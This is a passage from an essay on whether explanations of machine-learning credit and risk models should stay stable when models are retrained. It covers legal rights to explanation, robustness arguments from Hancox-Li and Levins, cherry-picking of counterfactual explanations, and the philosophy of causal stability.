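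The explanation method can even affect which model appears more stable. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared three image-recognition networks that diagnose lung disease from chest X-rays. They used two methods that highlight the parts of an image a prediction depends on, and measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped between an earlier and a later stage of training, with 1 meaning identical areas. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable network, at 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable, at 0.690 against 0.643 for InceptionV3. The third network, ResNet50V2, was the least stable with both methods.

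The retraining in this experiment also made the networks more accurate. In the earlier networks, only the final layers had been trained for the new task, while in the later ones deeper layers had been adjusted as well. Their AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, with a maximum of 1, rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99. Elangovan and Ting reduced the effect of this improvement by using only the 2,430 images (out of 3,354) that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages. Even so, the highlighted areas may have moved partly because the networks had learned something. The result is therefore better evidence about the role of the explanation method than about how much explanations move when nothing else improves.

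### Accuracy as a guide to volatility

Both the counterfactual and the attribution studies found that explanations can change a lot without any real fall in accuracy. It would still be useful if explanations changed less between models with closer accuracies, because a bank could then treat a small difference in accuracy as a sign that its explanations had changed little.

Apicella and colleagues' results make this unlikely. They repeated their comparison with margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points below the best accuracy. On the image data, networks within 0.1 points of the best shared about as many top features as networks within 3 points. On the spoken letters, average accuracy was 86.2% for networks with different starting weights and 86.3% for networks with different dropout, but those with different starting weights agreed clearly less. Elangovan and Ting's X-ray results support the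 same conclusion. ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 both reached 97.3% accuracy, but their overlaps with LayerCAM were 0.519 and 0.777 respectively. DenseNet201 was less accurate, at 93.6%, yet its explanations were more stable than ResNet50V2's with both methods.

A large fall in accuracy, such as the one of about 23 points in Christodoulou and Sun's synthetic data, forces many decisions to change, but a half-point fall guarantees a change in only one prediction in 200. For changes this small, the type of retraining and the explanation method are much better predictors of whether an explanation will survive. On HELOC, with the same networks and retraining, between 52% and 100% of counterfactuals survived, depending on the method.

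The applicant's explanation could have changed just as much if the bank had retrained its model and accuracy had stayed at exactly 90%, or had risen. In the original question, the half-point drop is what makes the volatility suspicious, but anyone who thinks her two explanations count against the method should object equally to such a change without any drop in accuracy. The bank also cannot excuse the change by saying that the new model is slightly worse.

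## The argument that a true explanation must change with the model

A defender of the bank can answer the applicant without mentioning accuracy. Two different models refused her, and true accounts of two different models will often differ. In steps, the argument is:

1. What the bank has to explain is the decision that this particular model made.
2. An explanation of that decision is good only if it is true of this model.
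3. Models with nearly the same accuracy can differ in what is true of them.
4. So a good explanation need not stay the same when the model changes slightly.

The premises are fairly convincing, but they don't establish the conclusion. Two models that differ in some respects still have a great deal in common, and the bank could choose its explanations from what they share.

### What the bank has to explain

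The applicant may want to know where she stands with the bank, whichever model it is running. If so, she would care little about a fact that will stop being true when the model is next retrained. So it isn't obvious that the explanation should be about one model's decision. The law is a useful test, since courts and legislators have had to settle what a person can demand after a refusal.

Wachter and colleagues thought in 2017 that the GDPR gave no binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has since decided otherwise. An Austrian operator had refused a customer a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had rated the customer's credit as insufficient by automated means. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the company must do more than hand over the algorithm.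 It must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in those data would have led to a different result, which is nearly a definition of a counterfactual explanation. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

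The phrase "actually applied" and the purpose of the right both support the bank's defender. As the law firm CMS reads the judgment, the explanation should enable people to obtain human intervention, express their own view and challenge the decision. To challenge a decision, a person needs to know what produced it, so a description of a later model doesn't help.

The premise also implies that the explanation of a particular decision should not change when the model does, which the defender may not expect. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the judgment came three years after the Austrian court sent its questions to Luxembourg in February 2022. A credit agency may well retrain its model in that time, and an explanation drawn from the newer model would describe a procedure that nobody had applied to this customer. Similarly, however often the bank retrains, it owes our applicant the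 same account of her first refusal, and it can give that account only if it keeps the old model or adequate records. The premise allows a different explanation only for her second refusal, because that is a different decision.

The EU's AI Act adds a further right to an explanation. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the current text of the provision, covers decisions that people make based on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most credit scoring. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The GDPR already covers fully automated refusals, so Article 86 should matter most where a loan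 officer decides with a model's help.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act but kept its general starting date of 2 August 2026 for Article 86. It postponed other parts of the Act to 2 December 2027, including the rules for classifying credit-scoring and similar systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply to any. The amended Act also exempts private lenders' existing systems unless their designs change significantly after that date. The exemption does not mention retraining, so lawyers may eventually dispute whether retraining that slightly changes a model counts as a significant design change.

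In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough, and the official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender may give "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a reason without saying how much income would have been enough.

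All these duties concern a decision already made, and none requires the nearest counterfactual or requires the next model to yield the same explanation. The American rule requires the principal reasons for a decision, and Article 86 requires its main elements. Both are less specific than a counterfactual and may stay the same more often after retraining. If the bank told our applicant that her income was too low for her debts, that could well be true of both its models, even though one counterfactual raised her income and the other cut her debt.

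### Truth as a requirement

The clearest case for requiring truth is an explanation method that always gives the same answer. Laugel and colleagues raise it while discussing a common measure of instability, which compares the counterfactual E(x) for a person x with the counterfactuals for similar people under the same model:

$$L(x) = \max_{x_j \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert x - x_j \rVert}$$

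A method that gives everyone the same explanation makes the top line zero everywhere, so it gets a perfect score "no matter how wrong it is". It would also score perfectly when only the model changes. If a bank told every refused applicant to earn £45,000, its explanations would be perfectly stable, but many would be false.

This shows that stability is not enough to make an explanation good. Stability might still be necessary, since the bank could require its explanations to be both stable and true. Some true explanations also stay the same when the model changes. Suppose the bank told every refused applicant that they would have got the loan with an income of £500,000 and no debts. That is probably true of every model the bank will ever train, but nobody would learn anything from it.

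Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, give practical reasons for requiring an explanation to be true. They want developers to check its faithfulness first, because developers can do this without involving users and because other faults are hard to interpret until they have. A method that computes its explanation from a fixed formula at least delivers what the formula defines. A counterfactual search may not find a counterfactual at all, because it minimises an objective function and may stop at an input that the model still rejects. ROAR-LIME had this problem on the wine-quality data in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison.

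Bove and colleagues also count an explanation as misleading if it faithfully explains a wrong prediction. They have in mind users who accept a mistaken output because it comes with a reason. But if the bank refused our applicant by mistake, she needs a faithful account of how that happened to contest the refusal. The argument requires only that the explanation be true of the model, whether or not the model is right, and this suits her better than their definition.

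The argument may still be too strict if "true" means exactly true. People often accept simplified explanations, and a method such as LIME only approximates the original model. If one model approves applicants with incomes from £45,000 and the next from £45,500, "about £45,000" is a fair description of both thresholds. So an explanation that only has to be approximately true can sometimes stay the same when the model changes. It must still change if it is badly wrong about the new model, for instance because £45,000 is now far too little.

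### From different models to different explanations

There is little doubt that different things can be true of models with similar accuracy. The competing classifiers that Marx and colleagues found for the COMPAS records gave many people different predictions. The case of the two-route applicant shows that a difference between models can also matter to someone both models refuse.

But two models can differ without affecting what the bank told this applicant. The old explanation becomes false, and the bank has to withdraw it, only if the new model would refuse her even with an income of £45,000. The explanation has then lost its continued validity. Otherwise it is true of both models, and something other than the need for a true explanation must have produced the new one.

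The retraining experiments suggest that an explanation can often stay the same and still be true. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, more than half of the old counterfactuals were also true of the new models even with the Wachter-style search, and nearly all were with RobX, which produces counterfactuals with larger changes. The claim that a true explanation must change with the model is therefore an exaggeration, since the bank can usually find one that stays true if it is willing to name a larger change.

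To close this gap, the argument also needs the premise that a good explanation should be informative about the model that made the decision. A counterfactual alone is not very informative, because it gives the model's output for only one input. If the decision boundary can have any shape, the outputs for all other inputs remain unknown. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, prove a result of this kind for a single, fixed model. They define a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x as informative if there is a box of inputs around x′ that the model also approves, or a box of people around x whom the model refuses but would approve after the same change.

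When features vary continuously, an exactly nearest counterfactual has neither box. The model must refuse every point on the straight line between the applicant and the counterfactual, because an approved point there would be nearer. Every box around the counterfactual therefore contains refusals. A person slightly further from approval than our applicant who made the same change would still be refused.

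Calling the counterfactual the *nearest* one makes up for this, because it means that every smaller change would have failed. With the spreads assumed earlier, an income of £45,000 is at a distance of 1.5, and an income of £40,000 with a debt of £10,500 is at 1.375. If £45,000 is the nearest counterfactual, she also knows that the old model would have refused her with the second set of figures. She learns about a whole region of the sheet instead of one point. But retraining can now make the explanation false in more ways. It can move the boundary outwards, so that £45,000 is too little, or create a closer counterfactual somewhere else.

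A claim that excludes more possibilities is true of fewer models. The explanation with £500,000 and no debts fits almost any lender's model, so it excludes hardly anything. With the premise about informativeness added, the argument shows that a detailed account of one model must have some instability. It doesn't establish how much detail an explanation should have. Someone checking only whether the bank used the right income figure needs less detail than an engineer looking for an error in the boundary.

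### An unsteady model or an unsteady method

The argument defends explanations that change because the model changed, not methods that give different explanations of the same model. From outside, the two can look alike. In the drawing by Laugel and colleagues mentioned earlier, one pair of neighbouring cases gets different counterfactuals because the classifier behaves erratically, and the method follows it. They conclude that stability still lacks a proper definition, since it is unclear when a variation comes from the method and when it comes from the data or the decision boundary. They also question how much stability to expect of counterfactuals, which are "by design as local as possible".

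An unsteady method can still give a true explanation every time. The random search in the DiCE tutorial produced counterfactuals with very different ages for one man from one unchanged model. Each counterfactual did reverse the prediction, so none of them violates Premise 2. But the differences between them give no information about the model, and someone who receives two such explanations in different months will naturally suppose that something at the bank has changed.

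So even someone who cares only about faithfulness has a reason to require that the same model, applied to the same person for the same purpose, yield the same explanation. Otherwise a change in the explanation wouldn't be evidence of a change in the model. A fixed random seed provides this stability for repeated requests, but the noise experiment showed that a random search can still jump to a different explanation when the model changes very slightly. An exact search, or a fixed rule for choosing among candidates, would do better.

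Bove and colleagues include instability in a typology of the ways explanations fail, which separates faults of the system from users' mistakes in interpreting it. A system can give a misleading explanation, or it can give several faithful pieces of information that contradict one another. The contradiction may be within one explanation, between different methods, or between explanations that one method gives when users expect them to agree. They call explanations of the last kind unstable. They assume at this stage that the explanations are faithful and the model is accurate, so they can count instability as a failure even when everything the user is told is true.

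Whether differing explanations are a failure depends on what the user needs, what she knows about the method and how similar she thinks the explanations should be. Explanations that describe a small neighbourhood in detail will vary more from case to case, and someone who asked for that detail may welcome the variation. Others may take it as proof that the model is unfair and reject the whole system. Bove and colleagues mainly discuss similar people under one model, but their point about expectations also applies when the model changes. The applicant expects similar explanations because she is dealing with the same bank, and the bank may expect them because the two accuracy figures are so close, but neither is a good reason to think the decision boundary near her is unchanged.

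This dependence on the user is right only for variation that comes from the model, not for variation that comes from random numbers. Even a user who understands the method perfectly learns nothing when random numbers change its answers, though the change may no longer surprise her. If she would benefit from seeing several counterfactuals, the bank can show them all at once.

Making the model steadier is another way to get explanations that are both true and stable. Bove and colleagues mention attempts to constrain models during training for this purpose. An applicant who objects to volatile explanations may have a legitimate complaint about how the bank builds its models, even if the bank describes each one faithfully.

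### Which truth to tell

Suppose two changes to a loan application are equally small, and either would have got the applicant her loan. A method that reports only one of them gives a true explanation, but nothing about the model favors that one over the other. If the next version of the software breaks ties differently, her explanation will change, even though both explanations are true. Faithfulness to the model allows this change but doesn't require it.

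Bove and colleagues also warn that where the interests of the organisation and the user conflict, the organisation can pick whichever true explanation suits it. Perhaps the bank's model would have approved our applicant if she had either had £15,000 more income or been ten years younger. A bank worried about an age discrimination claim will mention only the income. Stable explanations would not prevent this, since a bank that mentioned income every time would hide the role of age more reliably than one whose explanations varied. A rule fixed in advance about which explanations the bank must disclose would help.

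Some true statements about a model also make poor explanations because they describe accidents of its training. Laugel and colleagues trained a classifier on two measurements of iris flowers, with one setting deliberately extreme. The classifier predicted a certain species in two small regions that contained no training examples. For a nearby flower, both search methods they tried returned a counterfactual in one of these regions.

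To detect such cases, they propose a test called connectedness. A counterfactual passes if a chain of small steps, all with the same model prediction, links it to a training example that the model classifies correctly. In this small experiment, 17.8% of the counterfactuals failed. Each was true of the classifier, but only because of how the classifier had filled in a gap in its data. These filled-in regions would probably disappear easily on retraining, and a reader who wanted the grounds for a decision would lose little if they did, but a developer looking for defects would want to know about them first.

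Readers also infer things that a true counterfactual does not imply. Günther and colleagues imagine a bank advising a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and come back at 34. She assumes that an even larger balance would not hurt her chances and that being two years older will not matter. She may also assume that people like her would get the same advice. None of these assumptions follows from the fact that one altered version of her record crosses the decision boundary, and with a complicated model they may all be false.

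Their remedy is an "explanation card", on which the lender states which of these inferences hold. In their example, from a decision tree trained on German credit data, the card advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice also holds for larger sums, but only if she does not open a current account. This improves on the bare counterfactual. However, the card describes what will happen when she reapplies, and its guarantees come from one fixed model. It should at least warn her that the lender may have retrained the model by then.

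A reader can also take the explanation as a statement about borrowers rather than about a model. An explanation that is true of one model, perhaps one of many equally accurate models that disagree, gives her little reason to believe the same is true of borrowers in general.

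## The argument that stable explanations show real patterns

Some people want to learn about borrowers from an explanation, and they care about the bank's model only as evidence. Hancox-Li, who worked at the American bank Capital One, based his argument for stable explanations on this aim. If many equally good models lead to the same explanation, it probably reflects something in the world. When the explanation changes with each model, any single one may be an accident of which model the developers kept.

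### What an explanation is meant to explain

Hancox-Li thinks researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good partly because they have not settled what it should explain. He lists four possibilities, without claiming that there are no others:

1. how the model produces its outputs for inputs close to a given one;
2. how the model turns inputs into outputs in general;
3. why a particular input led to a particular output, and how the input would have to change to lead to another;
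4. how the model captures real patterns in the data.

Only the last of these involves the relation between the model and the world, and Hancox-Li requires stability only there. In that case, models that predict similarly well (the Rashomon set) should lead to the same explanation. He agrees with the bank's defender that someone who only wants to know how one model works should expect a different model to have a different explanation.

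Hancox-Li believes that people want to know about real patterns more often than they realise. Physicians, for example, use models to find hypotheses worth investigating. Developers need real patterns too, though Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had suggested that an unstable explanation may be good enough for debugging. Hancox-Li accepts this if debugging means checking that the model computes what it should. But a developer who wants the next version to be more accurate has to decide what data to collect and how to combine the features, and an explanation that reflects an accident of the present version is a poor guide to those decisions.

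Hancox-Li's most controversial case is the refused loan applicant. Someone who asks why she was refused tends to hear the answer as a justification, and people expect a justification to rest on something real, such as the fact that people who repaid past loans tend to repay new ones. If a hundred other explanations would have worked equally well, Hancox-Li would feel that the bank had withheld crucial information by giving only one. He calls this "a form of miseducation" when the listener is a layperson, though a data scientist would know that developers routinely discard many good models.

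### Agreement as evidence of reality

The idea that agreement indicates reality is old in science, but philosophers often trace its modern form to the biologist Richard Levins. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need a hundred equations that nobody could solve. Biologists therefore simplify, and then cannot tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplification. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models led to similar results, he called the result a robust theorem, and he summed up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

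One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. He reached it with a graphical model, an optimisation argument and a simple genetic model. He also gave a result that is not robust, namely that a high rate of increase r leads to a smaller average population. Some standard models imply this, but an extra term for predation can reverse it. If a population x with a maximum sustainable size K grows according to

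$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r x (K - x)}{K} - p x$$

where p is the rate of predation and is smaller than r, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments, measuring instruments and the senses. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), he says the common aim is to separate the real from the illusory. The investigator collects several independent ways of reaching a result, looks for what stays the same across them, finds out how far the agreement extends, and explains any failures.

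Hancox-Li adapts this to machine learning by calling an explanation robust if people can generate it in several at least partly independent ways, which may use different models or different explanation methods. He gives three reasons to trust such an explanation: it doesn't depend on any one doubtful assumption, it survives small errors in the input, and several methods are unlikely to all be wrong at once.

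The last reason is that several independent methods are less likely to all fail than any one of them is. Suppose a method has eleven steps, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong. If any error makes the method fail, it fails with probability 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%. Three independent methods that each fail 20% of the time all fail together with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

The probability that an agreed answer is wrong is slightly different. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether income matters more than debt, all three methods are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. They therefore agree 52% of the time, and about 1.5% of their agreed answers (0.8/52) are wrong. Three mediocre methods can thus give a very reliable answer when they agree, provided they are independent.

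### What shared data does to the argument

Models in a Rashomon set usually learn from the same records, so they are not independent in the way this calculation requires. Suppose the records are misleading 10% of the time, and every method that uses them is then wrong. To keep each method's overall failure rate at 20%, let each fail independently 11.1% of the time when the records are sound. The probability that all three fail is now

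$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111^3 \approx 0.101$$

This is more than twelve times the earlier figure, and about 14% of agreed answers are wrong instead of 1.5%. Adding more models hardly helps, because even a thousand would all be wrong together at least 10% of the time.

Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", where people wrongly presume that their methods are independent. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that using different materials or assumptions doesn't guarantee independence in the sense that matters for probabilities. Hancox-Li acknowledges the difficulty. Much of his argument depends on the sense in which the models in a Rashomon set are even partly independent, but he leaves that question to future work in a footnote.

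Levins faced a similar objection. Orzack and Sober pointed out that if all the models in a group are false, a conclusion does not become true because every one of them implies it. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that each model has a core C, which they all share, and a part V that varies from model to model. If C together with V₁ implies a result R, C together with V₂ implies it too, and so on, then

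$$C \,(V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } V_3 \dots) \Rightarrow R$$

If the varied parts cover all the admissible alternatives, the core alone implies R. If they cover many but not all, the biologist can be more confident that the core implies R. The biologist still needs observations to determine whether the core is true.

The bank's models share a core, which is the training records and the way the bank collected them. They differ in their random seeds, model types and settings. Levins's reply suggests that if the explanation is the same for every model, it follows from the records and doesn't depend on the developers' choices. This matters because the retraining experiments found that a new random start alone can overturn many explanations.

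But agreement between models doesn't correct errors in the records they were trained on. If clerks often enter repaid loans as defaults, the models' explanations may agree on a threshold that reflects the clerks' errors more than the borrowers' behavior. Retraining on a new sample of borrowers would be a more independent check, unless the same clerks keep the new records. It would be better to compare the explanation with data that someone else collected in a different way.

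Another objection is that some real phenomena are very sensitive to conditions, so a true account of them should change when the conditions do. Hancox-Li allows for this in chaotic systems, but thinks they are rare. A stronger reply is that the objection concerns changes of input, while his main requirement concerns changes of model. Suppose families lose a benefit once their income passes a legal limit, and many then fall behind on their loans. Two families with almost the same income, but on opposite sides of the limit, should get different explanations. But good models trained on enough of these families should all learn the limit, so each family's explanation could still be the same across models.

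Critics may also say that a predictive model need not represent causes, so its explanations have no real pattern to match. Hancox-Li answers that a pattern can be real without being causal. Two features may be related because they have a common cause, or because each is a proxy for something missing from the data. Few real processes work like a decision tree, yet a tree can reveal which features interact. This is a fair defence of stable explanations as sources of hypotheses, but it does not assure the applicant that a higher income would make her more likely to repay. That claim needs a separate argument about the stability of causal relations.

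The bank's two explanations raise a more specific difficulty. In the two-route example, the applicant's nearest counterfactual switched from income to debt, although both models had learned the same pattern and differed only slightly in their income thresholds. Treating the switch as evidence that the models had learned different patterns about borrowers would be a mistake. Counterfactuals belong to the third item on Hancox-Li's list, and a nearest counterfactual shows so little of what a model has learned that its instability is weak evidence about the fourth. A description of the whole model, or the importance of each feature across many cases, would be a better test of whether models have learned the same patterns in the world.

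### Race and criminal history in models of reoffending

Hancox-Li's main example of disagreement between good models uses a measure of this broader kind. Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, studied records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Their models predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years from six yes-or-no features, including whether the defendant was black and whether he or she had a prior crime on record. To measure how much a model f relies on feature j, they shuffled that feature's values among the defendants and calculated how much the model's loss L grew:

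$$mr_j(f) = \frac{L(f;\ \text{feature } j \text{ shuffled})}{L(f;\ \text{original data})}$$

An importance value of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. The researchers computed these values for a large sample of models whose loss was close to the lowest possible, instead of reporting one value per feature. They call the collection a variable importance cloud.

Among the logistic regressions, reliance on criminal history reached about 1.13 and reliance on race about 1.05. Dong and Rudin plotted four of the six features and found good models that did not rely on each one. They also found that near the edge of the cloud, a model that relied less on criminal history had to rely more on race to stay equally good. Decision trees showed a similar pattern. Dong and Rudin conclude that race tends to be important only when criminal history is not. Their figures support a weaker claim, because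 in the logistic models that relied most on race, reliance on criminal history was still between 1.025 and 1.075, about as high as reliance on race.

Dong and Rudin present the result as a correction to the news organisation ProPublica, which had found a linear model of the COMPAS risk scores that depended on race and inferred that COMPAS did too. They are right that one such model does not prove this. However, their own models predict reoffending, not the COMPAS scores, so those models don't settle what COMPAS depends on.

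For Hancox-Li, the example shows why "the explanation" from a single good model can mislead. A good model that ignores race does not show that race is unrelated to reoffending in these data. But the example also suggests that he is wrong to look for agreement between individual explanations. Those are unstable, while the trade-off between race and criminal history is a fact about the whole set of good models and may well be the real pattern. Hancox-Li comes close to saying so when he recommends summaries such as variable importance clouds to give people a fuller picture. *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning* (Ning, Ong and colleagues, 2021) has since extended the approach to SHAP by pooling its scores across good models.

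Cynthia Rudin sees the abundance of good models as an advantage because, as Hancox-Li reports her view, an expert can add further requirements to a model without losing accuracy. Dong and Rudin argue that if some good models use neither race nor gender, developers should choose one of those. They demonstrate the method on a survey about coffee-shop coupons, using a feature they distrusted: respondents' answers about whether they had somewhere urgent to be. The best model's reliance on that feature was 1.10. They found another model with a reliance of 1.06, though its loss was about 3% higher.

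The two views conflict less than they may seem to. Rudin is choosing a model to make decisions with, and if that model ignores gender, an explanation that leaves gender out is true of it. Hancox-Li worries about what people will infer from that explanation and about who chooses the model.

### Choosing the flattering explanation

An organisation with many good models can pick the one whose explanation customers or regulators will like best. Hancox-Li calls this a moral hazard. Experts can rule out some models as unrealistic, but when many features are entangled they can rarely narrow the choice to one, and the organisation chooses among the rest. A model that appears to ignore race may use a combination of other features as a stand-in for it, which a layperson is unlikely to suspect.

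The evidence he cites is about choosing among explanations of one fixed model. Aïvodji and colleagues took an unfair model, generated many simple lists of rules that approximated it, and selected the lists that looked fairer. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether this kind of selection affects people's opinion of a model. They first asked participants which factors a bail decision should not depend on, and the participants named race and gender. They then showed that participants found explanations of a bail model much more acceptable when they left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well. This confirms that the choice of explanation can change people's opinion of a model, but it doesn't show how often organisations make such choices on purpose.

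Someone explaining a decision can often choose among many counterfactual explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten counterfactual methods gave for one applicant in an Australian credit data set, and they vary widely. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, cite experiments in which a user could often include or exclude a particular feature by choosing among several methods. Those experiments compared ten methods on 40 data sets, with 200 cases for each of two types of classifier. For the average case, more than 99.6% of the features were missing from at least one of the ten explanations, so a lender could leave out almost any feature. Including a chosen feature was harder, since only about 62% of features appeared in any of the ten.

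The figure of 99.6% is less alarming than it looks because many counterfactuals change only a few features, so most explanations leave out most features, including those that had no influence on the decision. The figure measures how easily a lender could omit a feature, not how often the omitted feature mattered. Also, not every choice of explanation has a motive. When explanation methods disagree, data scientists often choose between them by rules of thumb, according to Krishna et al. (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. But the person who receives the explanation cannot tell whether it was chosen out of habit or deliberately. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn of the "unchecked power" that such explanations give to decision makers.

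### Stability or disclosure

If every good model and every method gave the same explanation, the bank could not pick the one it preferred. But requiring them to agree would not make them agree, and where they don't, a rule that allows only stable explanations could make matters worse. In Dong and Rudin's logistic models, none of the four plotted features was important to every good model. An explanation limited to what all good models rely on would leave out all four, even if the model a court used relied heavily on race.

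The earlier example of a bank that hid the role of age showed that stability over time doesn't remove the choice either, but stability does prevent some tricks. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained models that seemed to make approval equally hard for two groups, but gave one group far easier routes to it after a tiny change to its members' records. Explanations that stayed the same under tiny changes of input would have prevented this.

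Hinns and colleagues found that disclosure has limits, although it seems the more direct remedy. They count an explanation as cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by a criterion fixed in advance. In their example, a lender prefers explanations with the fewest changes. One applicant would have got her loan if she had been male, but the lender breaks its own rule by telling her only that she would have got it with 10,000 more in income and two more years of work.

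A lender can get around this by choosing the rule after seeing the explanations. In another of their examples, the explanation with the fewest changes alters income and gender. If the lender instead claims to have used a standard measure of distance, an explanation that doesn't change gender ranks first, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the one that does.

Hinns and colleagues also tested what an auditor could detect. They explained a random forest trained on the Adult data with DiCE's random search, using ten seeds per person, and secretly avoided explanations that changed sex, marital status or relationship. When they claimed to have picked the closest counterfactual, the auditor could catch them by rerunning the code. When they claimed to have picked the one with the fewest changes, the auditor could catch them in none of the first ten cases and only eight of the first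 hundred.

An auditor without the seeds is worse off. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs in which one search could change sensitive features and the other could not. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it would have looked better by that measure. Even an auditor who can reproduce every explanation learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The lender may have tried other procedures without disclosing them.

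They therefore recommend limiting the choice beforehand. Regulators and banks would agree on the method, the distance measure and the type of model, and lenders would declare their random seeds before seeing any results. Even someone who cares only about faithfulness has reason to want this modest sort of stability, and the explanation could still change when the model does.

Telling applicants about the alternatives is harder than telling an auditor. Wachter and colleagues favoured giving people several counterfactuals, and *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* notes that loan applicants can benefit from this. But Hancox-Li acknowledges that when Lakkaraju and Bastani built a tool for exploring different explanations of a model, most of their participants did not trust it.

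An auditor with access to the model can check whether it uses gender, the most important suspicion in these examples, without relying on explanations. She can change each applicant's recorded gender, leave everything else unchanged, and count how many decisions change. This test would identify the woman's case in the example by Hinns and colleagues, whichever explanation the lender had sent her. It would miss a model that infers gender from other features. Detecting that requires studying many applicants' records and decisions.

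## Stability as a virtue of causal explanations

Hancox-Li values stable explanations as evidence of real patterns. Some philosophers of science value stability even in explanations already known to be true, because they hold that a true causal explanation is better if it would have remained true in many other circumstances.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

David Lewis introduced the distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation in 1986 by comparing two ways of causing a death. In the first, he writes a strong letter of recommendation, and a candidate gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else. That person takes a job elsewhere and displaces another candidate, and so on. Many of them marry people they would never have met without the letter, and their descendants are born and eventually die. On Lewis's theory, the letter caused these deaths, because they would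 not have happened without it. He called this causation sensitive, because countless small changes could have broken the chain from the letter to any particular death. In the second case, someone shoots a victim at point-blank range. Lewis called this causation insensitive, because only something remarkable could have saved the victim.

Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, developed this into an account of how people judge causal claims. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. Two conditional statements support the claim that the rock's impact caused the shattering:

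1. If the rock hits the bottle, the bottle shatters.
2. If the rock does not hit the bottle, the bottle does not shatter.

The claim is insensitive if these statements would still hold under different background conditions, meaning circumstances the claim doesn't mention. The rock would also have broken the bottle on a warmer day or at a slightly different speed. But suppose Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle shatters. The bottle would not have shattered if she hadn't scratched her nose, but that connection depends on Billy's promise, and people find it odd to call the scratch the cause.

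Woodward thinks statement 1, which goes from the cause to the effect, matters much more than statement 2. He imagines that a large meteor hits him and he never writes his essay. The strike would have stopped him in almost any circumstances. Without it, he might still not have written the essay, for instance if nobody had invited him to give the talks that led to it. Statement 2 is therefore very sensitive to circumstances, yet nobody objects to calling the meteor the cause.

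Only some imaginable changes count against a causal claim. A steel barrier in front of the bottle would have stopped the rock, but most people consider that too large a departure from what happened. Which changes count also depends on the field of study. Woodward notes that economists care whether their generalizations would still hold if relative costs changed, but rarely whether they would hold if consumers had brain surgery.

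### Holding widely and stating the conditions

*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) describes two ways to improve an unstable claim, called breadth and guidance. Suppose a gene makes people take risks, and a woman who has it goes bungee-jumping. The claim that the gene causes bungee-jumping holds only where people can afford to bungee-jump and have somewhere to do it. The claim that the gene causes risk-taking holds in those circumstances and many more, so it has greater breadth.

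A causal claim provides guidance when it states the conditions on which it depends. For example, high cholesterol causes heart disease only if the cholesterol is low-density. The claim that high levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease covers the same patients as the vaguer claim about cholesterol, but it specifies which patients they are.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, emphasise guidance. One of their examples is Galileo's law for falling objects. Near the surface of the Earth, an object falls a height h (in metres) in t seconds, where

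$$h = 4.9\,t^2$$

An object dropped from 49 metres therefore lands after about 3.2 seconds. On Mars it would take about 5.1 seconds, so the law fails there. Newton's laws replace the number 4.9 with an expression that contains the planet's mass M and radius R. For drops that are short compared with R,

$$h = \frac{GM}{2R^2}\,t^2$$

where G is the gravitational constant. The planet was a background condition of Galileo's law, but its mass and radius are variables in Newton's. Hitchcock and Woodward consider this perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation, because it shows more of what the outcome depends on.

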